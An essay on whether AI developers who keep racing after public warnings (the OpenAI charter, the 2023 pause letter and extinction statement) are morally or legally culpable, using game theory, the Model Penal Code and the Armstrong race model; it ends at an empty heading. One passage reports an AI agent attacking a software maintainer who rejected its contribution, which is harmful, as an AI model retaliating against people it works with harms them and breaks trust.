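# Do public warnings about the AI race make those who keep racing culpable?

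## The "no culpable actor" defence and what it would take to defeat it

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. This competition can lead developers to move faster or take less care than they would if everyone else also slowed down, a pressure that writers on AI policy call race dynamics. When a race causes harm, it may not be obvious who is responsible, because no developer wanted the harm and each can blame the others. Researchers have publicly described this danger since 2013, and the heads of several leading developers have since done the same while their companies have kept competing.

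The "no culpable actor" defence is the claim that nobody is to blame for a harm because it emerged from a structure that no single actor chose or controlled. The defence has some merit, because people do sometimes jointly cause harms that none of them could have foreseen or stopped. It is harder to say whether it covers companies that keep racing after reading, or signing, warnings about the race, partly because the defence uses the vocabulary of structural risk, an idea in AI policy that its originators used for a different purpose.

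### Structural risk

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is unethical use, such as faking a politician's voice. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the system or the system that failed. The chain of causes is often much longer, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to look further back along it.

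Their example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example works as long as they could have had this effect, since nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. Structural risk is risk that arises from how a technology changes incentives and competition. The influence also runs the other way, because existing competition, including the AI race, affects how much care people take in building AI.

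When people talk about misuse and accidents, they assume that a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, could have greatly reduced the risk by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

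This is advice about where policy can do most good, not a theory of blame. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not say that nobody is to blame for structural harms. They mention punishing culpable individuals as one of the measures that a narrow view favours, and they object that such measures leave too much out. The avalanche example implies little about fault, because a skier who ducks under the rope onto a closed slope has duties that snow does not, however steep the slope was.

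In their best example of competition causing harm, people made a dangerous choice. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressures also had to change. One can accept that conclusion and still think the engineers did wrong. They could have prevented this death on their own by leaving the brake on, so a harm can have both structural causes and identifiable people who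 could have stopped it.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that draws heavily on the 2019 article, makes the same allowance in general terms. It treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category of risks that involve no human fault. The post nonetheless said that the Uber crash was well described as an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe and had put looking good first, perhaps telling themselves that they had no choice. The post's author largely agreed.

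### An argument about words

The most pointed discussion of how calling a risk "structural" affects blame took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argues that most of the existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is structural in the way that climate change is. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who built the system, who should have known better and some of whom almost certainly did. He also objects that "misuse" implies a villain, when hardly anybody wants to destroy the world and most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

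Steven Byrnes, one of the researchers who answered, wanted to keep a word for the case in which an AI system kills everyone and the people who turned it on did not want that. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident". This did not persuade Byrnes, who had a fair point about usage. The presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

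Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the two words had the opposite connotations. He wrote that when a company deploys a product, "accident" invites blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". Krueger called this a good point and granted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural". But he still thought the word often described reality better, because people who hear only about accidents conclude that developers should be more careful and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

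Shah was reporting a connotation, and nobody in the thread argued that no one is in the wrong when a harm has structural causes. But the connotation also appears in technical writing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence safe. An overview figure describes structural risks as harms from dynamics "where no single agent is at fault". The text defines them differently, as harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not by itself have prevented.

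An agent can be at fault for a harm even when no single change would have prevented it. Suppose two arsonists, neither knowing of the other, set fire to opposite ends of a house, and either fire would have been enough to destroy it. Changing one arsonist's behaviour would not have saved the house, but both are at fault. The inference from "no single change would have prevented it" to "no single agent is at fault" therefore needs a further premise, that people are at fault only for what they could have prevented alone. The paper does not defend that premise and does not need to, because it leaves structural risks out of its scope as problems that often call for new norms or institutions. However, anyone who uses the defence to excuse a developer needs the premise to be true.

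### Ignorance and powerlessness

The defence can be a plea of ignorance, that nobody knew the harm was coming or intended it, or a plea of powerlessness, that none of the actors could have prevented the harm alone, whatever they knew. Either can be true without the other. The arsonists were powerless but knew exactly what they were doing. A lone farmer who poisons a well with a chemical that every expert thought safe had full control, but didn't know the chemical was harmful.

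A warning can weaken the plea of ignorance. It doesn't affect the plea that no harm was intended, but that plea is weak anyway, since drunk drivers are culpable even though they don't intend to hit anyone. How much a warning weakens the plea of ignorance depends on whether it reached the people who made the decisions, whether it described the kind of harm that later happened, and whether they had reason to take it seriously. If they signed the warning, it reached them, and their signatures are strong evidence that they had reason to take it seriously.

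Looking away is not much of a defence either. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?*, a philosophical article, states the usual excuse, that the agent did not know and could not have known. One of its examples is an energy company's chief executive who does not realise how much carbon dioxide a strategy will produce. Robaey (2016), in *Gone with the Wind*, a study of responsibility for genetically modified seed that spreads into other people's fields, adopts the philosopher William FitzPatrick's view that ignorance is culpable if the agent could reasonably have been expected to correct it but failed to do so through vices such as overconfidence, dismissiveness or incuriosity. Once a danger has been on the front pages, saying "we never looked into it" comes close to admitting this kind of ignorance.

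A warning does not directly weaken the plea of powerlessness, because a developer that learns of the danger gains no control over its rivals. Public warnings can still matter indirectly, because they change what the other members of the group know. *Being implicated*, a philosophical article on guilt over outcomes, illustrates this with a case in which a normally reliable source wrongly tells a large group of boat owners that a paint solvent is harmless. They pour enough of it into a lake to kill the fish many times over. Adam, who knows that the solvent is toxic, pours in a little too, but his share makes no difference. The article concludes that we may fittingly resent Adam's recklessness but not hold the dead fish against him, and that this would change if all the others had also contributed culpably.

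Not everyone will share that verdict, but if it is right, a developer who is the only one warned is in Adam's position, open to criticism for its conduct but perhaps not for the disaster. If all the developers are warned, there is no innocent crowd, and each can share the blame for what they do together, even if none could have prevented it alone.

### The conditions for blame

Philosophers commonly group the requirements for moral responsibility under two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have had enough control over the act and known enough about it. Robaey gives a longer list for blame after the fact: freedom of action, capacity, foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality. This section applies four conditions to the race: the actor contributed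 to the harm, the contribution was wrong, the actor knew or should have known what it might lead to, and the actor had a real alternative. A warning helps show that the actor knew or should have known of the danger, but it does not by itself establish wrongdoing. A surgeon knows that one patient in fifty will die of a certain operation and does no wrong by operating, because the patients would do worse without it and have agreed to the risk. Developers who admit the danger and carry on usually make a similar argument about the benefits of AI, but bystanders have not agreed to the risk.

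When many people take part, it is hard to establish what each contributed and what alternatives each had. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson proposed asking whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and did so without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion, instead of following the usual practice of blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the whole body at once. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applied this test to disasters in large organisations and found most of the familiar excuses weak. Failing to foresee the particular blunder does not excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were probable, as lapses in safety are when people have strong incentives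 to finish fast. People who say "I had no choice" generally mean that they disliked their choices, and if "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse everybody in turn. Thompson admits that the disaster may still look larger than the sum of the individual shares of blame.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. It arises when a collective can reasonably be held responsible but none of its individual members can. On that definition, nobody can cite the problem of many hands to excuse individuals, because showing that the problem exists already requires showing that no individual can reasonably be held responsible. The AI race also differs from Thompson's bureaucracies. There are few leading developers, and each has a board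 and a chief executive who can decide when to release a product. Short of a government, however, they have no common superior with the authority to change the terms on which they compete.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) gives the defence more support than this. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, it argues that certain arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries, until the arrangement itself changes. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can pass judgment and impose consequences. Its test case is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One such agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person operating it. This is a real gap in accountability, but it does not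 cover rival developers with registered offices, who can be identified. If no forum has power over them, they may not have to answer for their conduct, but they may still be at fault. Two ideas the paper discusses should also make one wary of the defence. One is the "accountability sink", a structure such as a dense bureaucracy that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer. The other is the finding that some organisations benefit from such structures and keep them going.

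*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who placed primary responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance actors. They also assigned deployers, infrastructure providers and users moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The report warns that when responsibility is spread this widely, it can end up with nobody. These are opinions about who should manage a risk, and blaming someone for a particular harm would require more.

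### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law draws finer distinctions about what a person knew than "knowing" and "not knowing". Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US states to draw on, is a standard American statement of them. It grades the states of mind that can make someone culpable for a result. An example with one car on a street shows how.

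A person acts purposely if he consciously aims to cause a result, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. Justice Elena Kagan gave an example of each in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving acts with knowledge, because he knows he will hit the pedestrian, even though he would prefer a clear road.

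Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A third driver on the same street is late for work and doing twice the limit past a school at closing time. He has seen the children but thinks he will probably get past without hitting one. Negligence is the failure to notice such a risk when the person should have noticed it. A fourth driver looks for a song on her phone the whole way down the street and never considers that a child might step out. In both cases, the Code also requires the lapse to be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in that situation, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

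The third driver is aware of the risk and the fourth is not, and a warning can supply that awareness. If a passenger had shouted "there are children" and the fourth driver had kept scrolling, the driver would no longer have been merely negligent. A warning seldom goes further and gives a defendant knowledge of the harm, because knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, and a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten is not practically certain of it. The Code also has a looser rule, under which awareness of a high probability is enough, but that rule applies to the existence of a fact, not to the result of one's conduct.

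A company may, however, be practically certain that its next release will push its rivals to hurry, while thinking it only possible that the hurry will end in disaster. It then knowingly adds to the pressure, but at most takes a risk of disaster. This is "knowing contribution", which means taking part in what leads to a harm while aware that one's part makes the harm more likely. The term is a moral description, and recklessness about a disaster still does not count as knowledge of it under the Code.

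Much then depends on whether the risk was "unjustifiable". Under the Code, the court weighs the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the actor knew of, and a developer will want to count its rivals' conduct among those circumstances. But it cannot rely on how it felt. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the LessWrong thread, warned that researchers who hear of "recklessness" will reflect that they do not feel reckless at work and conclude that they are not to blame. The legal test is whether they were aware of the risk and went ahead, even if they felt calm about it.

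### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

The plea of powerlessness usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory. In a version with two AI laboratories, A and B, each can race or hold back, and neither can bind the other. The invented numbers below rank the outcomes for each laboratory from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
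| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

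*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) derives this result for AI development. Under its assumptions, acceleration by everyone is the only equilibrium, although coordinated restraint would be better for all, including the eventual winners, because nobody can opt out of an existential catastrophe. The paper adds a psychological reason for racing. Developers and states see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and catastrophe as a possible and later one, so those who dislike risk race faster. The paper also holds that leading actors recognise the catastrophic risks, which weakens any claim that they are ignorant of them.

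The model is persuasive as an explanation of why each laboratory races, but incomplete as an excuse. Its payoffs cover only what each laboratory stands to gain or lose, not the harm a disaster would do to other people. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when both race and 2 per cent when neither does. If only A holds back, the chance might stay at 10 per cent or fall to 6, and the payoffs are compatible with either. A is powerless only if the chance stays at 10 per cent. If it falls to 6, A could have made everyone safer by itself and declined because of what it would lose, which is a different defence from powerlessness. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said that the risk would stay about the same in "many situations", not all, so a developer that relies on this point has to show that it holds in its own case.

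The ranking of the payoffs is open to doubt as well. A laboratory that took the danger seriously enough might prefer joint restraint to racing alone, since a lone winner would also suffer the catastrophe. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table reflects this preference, and racing is then no longer always the best choice. Each laboratory instead does best by doing what the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both show restraint, and the outcome depends on what each laboratory expects of the other.

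Public warnings differ from private ones because of such expectations. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If each laboratory commissioned a confidential study and all the studies found the same danger, every laboratory would know of it, but A might still believe that B thought the danger unreal and would race regardless. That belief is hard to maintain once the heads of both have signed a public statement, like the open letters of 2023. This can be enough to make restraint reasonable in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma racing is still the better choice unless an agreement with penalties, or a law, changes the payoffs.

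Even there, common knowledge weakens one part of a developer's claim that it was powerless. A developer that cannot stop the race alone may still be able to propose terms, support a law or accept inspection, and it can no longer say that talks were useless because its rivals did not see the problem. Whether such steps were a real alternative depends on what else an agreement needs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention a shared view of where to draw the lines, technical means of checking compliance, and political means of punishing violations. They observe that states have reached such agreements under strain before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol.

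## The public record of warnings up to 2023

By the middle of 2023, researchers had published a mathematical model of the AI race, OpenAI had promised in its charter to leave the race under certain conditions, and tens of thousands of people had signed open letters about the dangers of AI. These texts vary in how directly they connect the danger to competition, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed some of the letters but not others. Anyone who uses the record as evidence of what a developer knew therefore has to check who made each statement and what it said.

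### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

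A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). It rises with the number of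 teams *n* and their enmity *e*, and falls as μ, the importance of capability relative to cutting corners, increases.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
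| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, information about capability raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to win, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The model leaves out the knowledge that one's rivals also fear a disaster, and that knowledge can help in a stag hunt.

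Adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Lower enmity always helps. Halving it cuts the 60 per cent chance in the table to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging.

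The model can also be used to test a team's claim that it is powerless to reduce the risk alone, although Armstrong and colleagues do not do so. In the 60 per cent case, each of the five teams sets its safety at 0.4. If one team took every precaution and the others changed nothing, it would win only about 3 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 58 per cent. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the same choice would lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 44 per cent. A lone team can therefore reduce the risk, though not by much in a crowded race. If all five took every precaution, there would be no disaster and each would still win one time in five.

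The report's warning is conditional. Armstrong and colleagues assume that powerful AI could cause a disaster and that skimping on precautions makes one more likely. They do not estimate the probability of a disaster or discuss any real company. A developer who read the report in 2013 would have learned how a race could erode safety, but not that a race was under way.

### Asilomar and the OpenAI charter

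Four years later, people in the industry were talking about an actual race. The "Race Avoidance" principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference on beneficial AI, says that teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article about that principle, quotes Elon Musk as saying that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that cutting corners on safety was selfish, since it increases the risk of harm to everyone for a better chance of private gain. So by August 2017, both the claim that companies have no choice but to race and an answer to it had been published.

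In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

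This promise is narrow because it covers only the last stage of the race and only a rival with the right values, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also gave a reason to keep competing in the charter, arguing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The company could race for years without breaking its word. But the clause is good evidence that OpenAI understood that competition can leave too little time for safety, since a promise to drop out would make little sense otherwise. The company cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published shortly before the open letters of 2023. OpenAI has since issued newer principles. In *Their principles*, the Substack writer caput counted two mentions of AGI in the newer document, compared with twelve in the charter. The charter is therefore evidence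 of OpenAI's views in those years and not necessarily of its policy now.

### An analysis from inside OpenAI

The fullest account of how competition can weaken AI safety came from three researchers who listed OpenAI as their affiliation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why companies in other industries where moving fast is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, do not all keep cutting safety to compete. They answered that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for those companies. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. If one company then cuts safety to get ahead, its rivals have a reason to do the same,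 and all of them can end up with riskier systems and no better competitive position.

Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, a category that includes the prisoner's dilemma. They also said that a company should cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is worth *a* to the company if the rival cooperates and *b* if it does not, and defecting is worth *c* and *d* in the same two cases.

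With the invented payoffs given earlier for that dilemma (*a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 4, *d* = 2), no value of *p* is high enough to justify holding back. In the stag hunt, where *a* is 4 and *c* is 3, a laboratory should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore recommended that developers make their shared concerns common knowledge, open more of their work to oversight, collaborate on research and reward high safety standards.

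Three OpenAI staff members hedged a good deal in their paper. They wrote that being first might not bring much advantage in AI, in which case the pressure to hurry would be weak. A company might also fail to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety, and so "defect without intending to". They thought it "far from a foregone conclusion" that the problem would arise or last. Their paper doesn't show what OpenAI's chief executive or board believed, but because of it the company can't easily say that nobody there had thought about the danger.

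### The letters of 2023 and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose it. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

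Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention a race, competition or a pause. The center wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It verified the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

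The heads of the best-known laboratories signed the statement but not the letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that no executives from the major AI companies had supported the letter. The most prominent exception among developers was Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image generators. The IET's *Experts call for a pause on out of control AI race* named him as a signatory.

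| | Pause letter (warns of a race) | Statement on AI Risk (warns of extinction) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Leaders of Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Musk, who had described the race in 2017, also signed the pause letter, and soon afterwards the Los Angeles Times mentioned reports that he was backing a rival to ChatGPT. None of the major laboratories paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop them. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

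### Awareness, belief and certainty

A record like this can show that a developer knew of a warning, believed it, or knew the harm would follow. The first is the easiest to show. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei confirmed their signatures, so they knew what the statement said. Someone who did not sign could hardly have missed it either, given the news coverage.

A signature is also good evidence of belief, but only of a fairly modest one. People call pandemics and nuclear war global priorities without expecting either this year, and a signatory could agree with the whole statement while putting the chance of extinction at 1 per cent, or at 30. The statement therefore does not show that anyone knew the harm would follow, because knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense requires practical certainty. It can help to show recklessness, for which awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk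 is enough, but other evidence would have to show how large a risk the signatory had in mind.

Warning of extinction is also different from warning that competition erodes care. Someone who signed the statement accepted that AI might be catastrophic, but not that competing makes a catastrophe more likely. The Center for AI Safety's list of dangers includes chemical weapons designed with AI, disinformation campaigns and loss of control. A laboratory head could believe in all of these and still think the world is safer with a careful company in front. A developer contributes knowingly only if it is aware that its own part makes the harm more likely. The link between competition and greater risk appears in Armstrong and colleagues, the charter, Askell and colleagues, and the pause letter.

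The case is therefore stronger against some developers than others. OpenAI had written of a dangerous race in its charter, and its chief executive, who had made similar remarks in 2015, signed the extinction statement. Musk and Mostaque signed the letter about the race. The two letters of 2023 show only that Hassabis and Amodei accepted the danger of extinction. Evidence of their views on competition would have to come from elsewhere, such as the statements that developers made in September 2026.

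The warning about competition also applies to more kinds of harm than the extinction statement does. If a company skips a test to beat a rival and its product injures somebody, the injury has little to do with the extinction statement, but it is what one would expect when competition erodes care. The Uber test car case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite was a harm of this kind, and it happened in the same year that OpenAI published its charter.

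### When experts disagree

Developers might reply that the experts disagreed, so a reasonable person could discount the warnings. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to notice and correct failures. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk.

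Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, no measurement we could make now would tell us much more about whether a nuclear war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe lack foundations, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They doubt that experts will ever reach a consensus.

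The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, rejects the idea that speculative risks can be given low priority as a class. The distinction between speculative and other risks is also a poor guide to blame. If a demolition crew brings down a house without checking whether anyone is inside, the fact that the house was already either empty or occupied does not excuse them, and their conduct is worse because they could have looked. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people are often found in houses, whereas nobody has ever seen an AI catastrophe. A developer who had studied the arguments and honestly found them weak would have some excuse for discounting the warnings of extinction.

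But the excuse would not cover the warnings about competition, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with them. They say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, as in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, leave military AI aside, and point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company with a reputation for care, outlasted two less careful rivals, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. Even so, they give developers and deployers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents. A developer that relies on their view may doubt that its haste could end the world, but it would struggle to claim that nobody expects haste to cause accidents.

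In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI companies are not directly responsible for the harm malicious users do with their tools. This may help defend a developer whose product someone misused, but it does less to defend one whose product failed because the developer rushed it.

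### Whether a signatory can cite the doubters

It seems that people who signed a warning cannot excuse themselves by pointing to others who doubted it. If a restaurant owner tells a health inspector that a batch of mushrooms may be poisonous, then serves them and makes his customers ill, it is no defense that a mushroom expert thought the batch was harmless. Expert disagreement excuses people who relied on the reassuring experts, but the owner had already told the inspector that he didn't share their confidence.

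This reply works, within limits. A signatory may change his mind for good reasons after signing, though he should then be able to say what they were. He may also have allowed for the doubters when he signed. For example, a laboratory head might have put the risk at 20 per cent but lowered it to 5 because many able people think it is zero. He can sign the statement honestly and still cite the doubters to explain why he thought the risk was worth taking, but he can't say he thought there was no risk.

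The reply also applies only to what the person signed. Altman cannot use other people's scepticism to deny having taken extinction seriously, but the statement he signed doesn't commit him to the pause letter's view that the race was out of control. OpenAI did take a view about races in its charter, but the danger it described there was in the late stages of development, and it might say that it had not yet reached them.

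### Warnings as publicity

Critics have also suggested that the developers' warnings were insincere. Shortly after the pause letter, Brian Merchant argued in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI served OpenAI's marketing by making people curious to try the product and businesses afraid of being left behind if they did not buy it. Merchant thought that a company with real concerns would not have put its technology into a search engine that billions of people could use. When the extinction statement came out, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that executives might be hoping to shape regulation, as social media companies had done. In 2026, Newport's *Dear AI Companies* revived the charge, called such warnings "doom trolling", and compared Anthropic's to an imaginary announcement by Ford that its trucks might burst into flames.

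If the critics are right and a chief executive did not believe his own warnings, he has a defence, because he was not consciously disregarding the risk he described. To use it, he would have to admit that he misled the public. He would still have known that serious people believed in the risk, so under the view of culpable ignorance that Robaey adopts, he would need a good explanation for never having looked into the risk.

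The publicity theory doesn't fit much of the record. Armstrong and colleagues had no product to sell in 2013. Many who signed the extinction statement were professors with nothing to gain from OpenAI's sales, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Merchant's inference from conduct is also weak, because people who sincerely fear a race may still take part in one, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Altman gave another explanation, that early release let the company make its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Developers' commercial interest is a reason to discount their estimates of how powerful their products are, but they can still believe the warnings they profit from.

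### Developers who did not sign, and employees

Not signing a letter proves very little. People may decline because they think the danger is imaginary, object to the wording or never sign such things. It would also be strange if a developer could improve its position simply by refusing to put its concerns in writing. Meta's leaders signed neither letter, so they can plead expert disagreement in a way Altman cannot. If they sincerely saw no substantial risk, they were not reckless. They might still have been negligent, since negligence depends on what a reasonable person in their position would have noticed, and by June 2023 that person would have known that the heads of three rival laboratories took the risk of extinction seriously.

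Employees vary more, though some put their own names to the warnings. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement, and Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* reported that DeepMind engineers had signed the pause letter. Others signed nothing, and a chief executive's signature is not evidence of what his staff believe. An accountant at OpenAI may know of the extinction statement only from the news and has no special reason to know whether the company is cutting corners.

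A researcher who tests models before release may know things about the race that no public letter contains, such as how much time the company allows for testing and whether it shortens that time when a rival announces a product. Nolan (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" after leaving. Such a researcher may know nearly as much as the chief executive, but she cannot slow the company down or negotiate with its rivals. She can usually refuse to sign off a test that she thinks is inadequate, or tell her superiors about the problem. If she says nothing, she may share the blame for a harm that an adequate test would have caught, even though she could have done nothing about the race itself.

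## The release of GPT-5 and how much risk is too much

A developer that admits AI could cause a catastrophe can still say that the risk was small enough to take. Drivers put strangers at some risk on every trip, and we don't blame them for that alone. Whether developers are culpable for going ahead therefore depends on what they knew, how likely the harm was, and why they took the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took up these questions in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), just before OpenAI released GPT-5.

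### The taxi and the bridge

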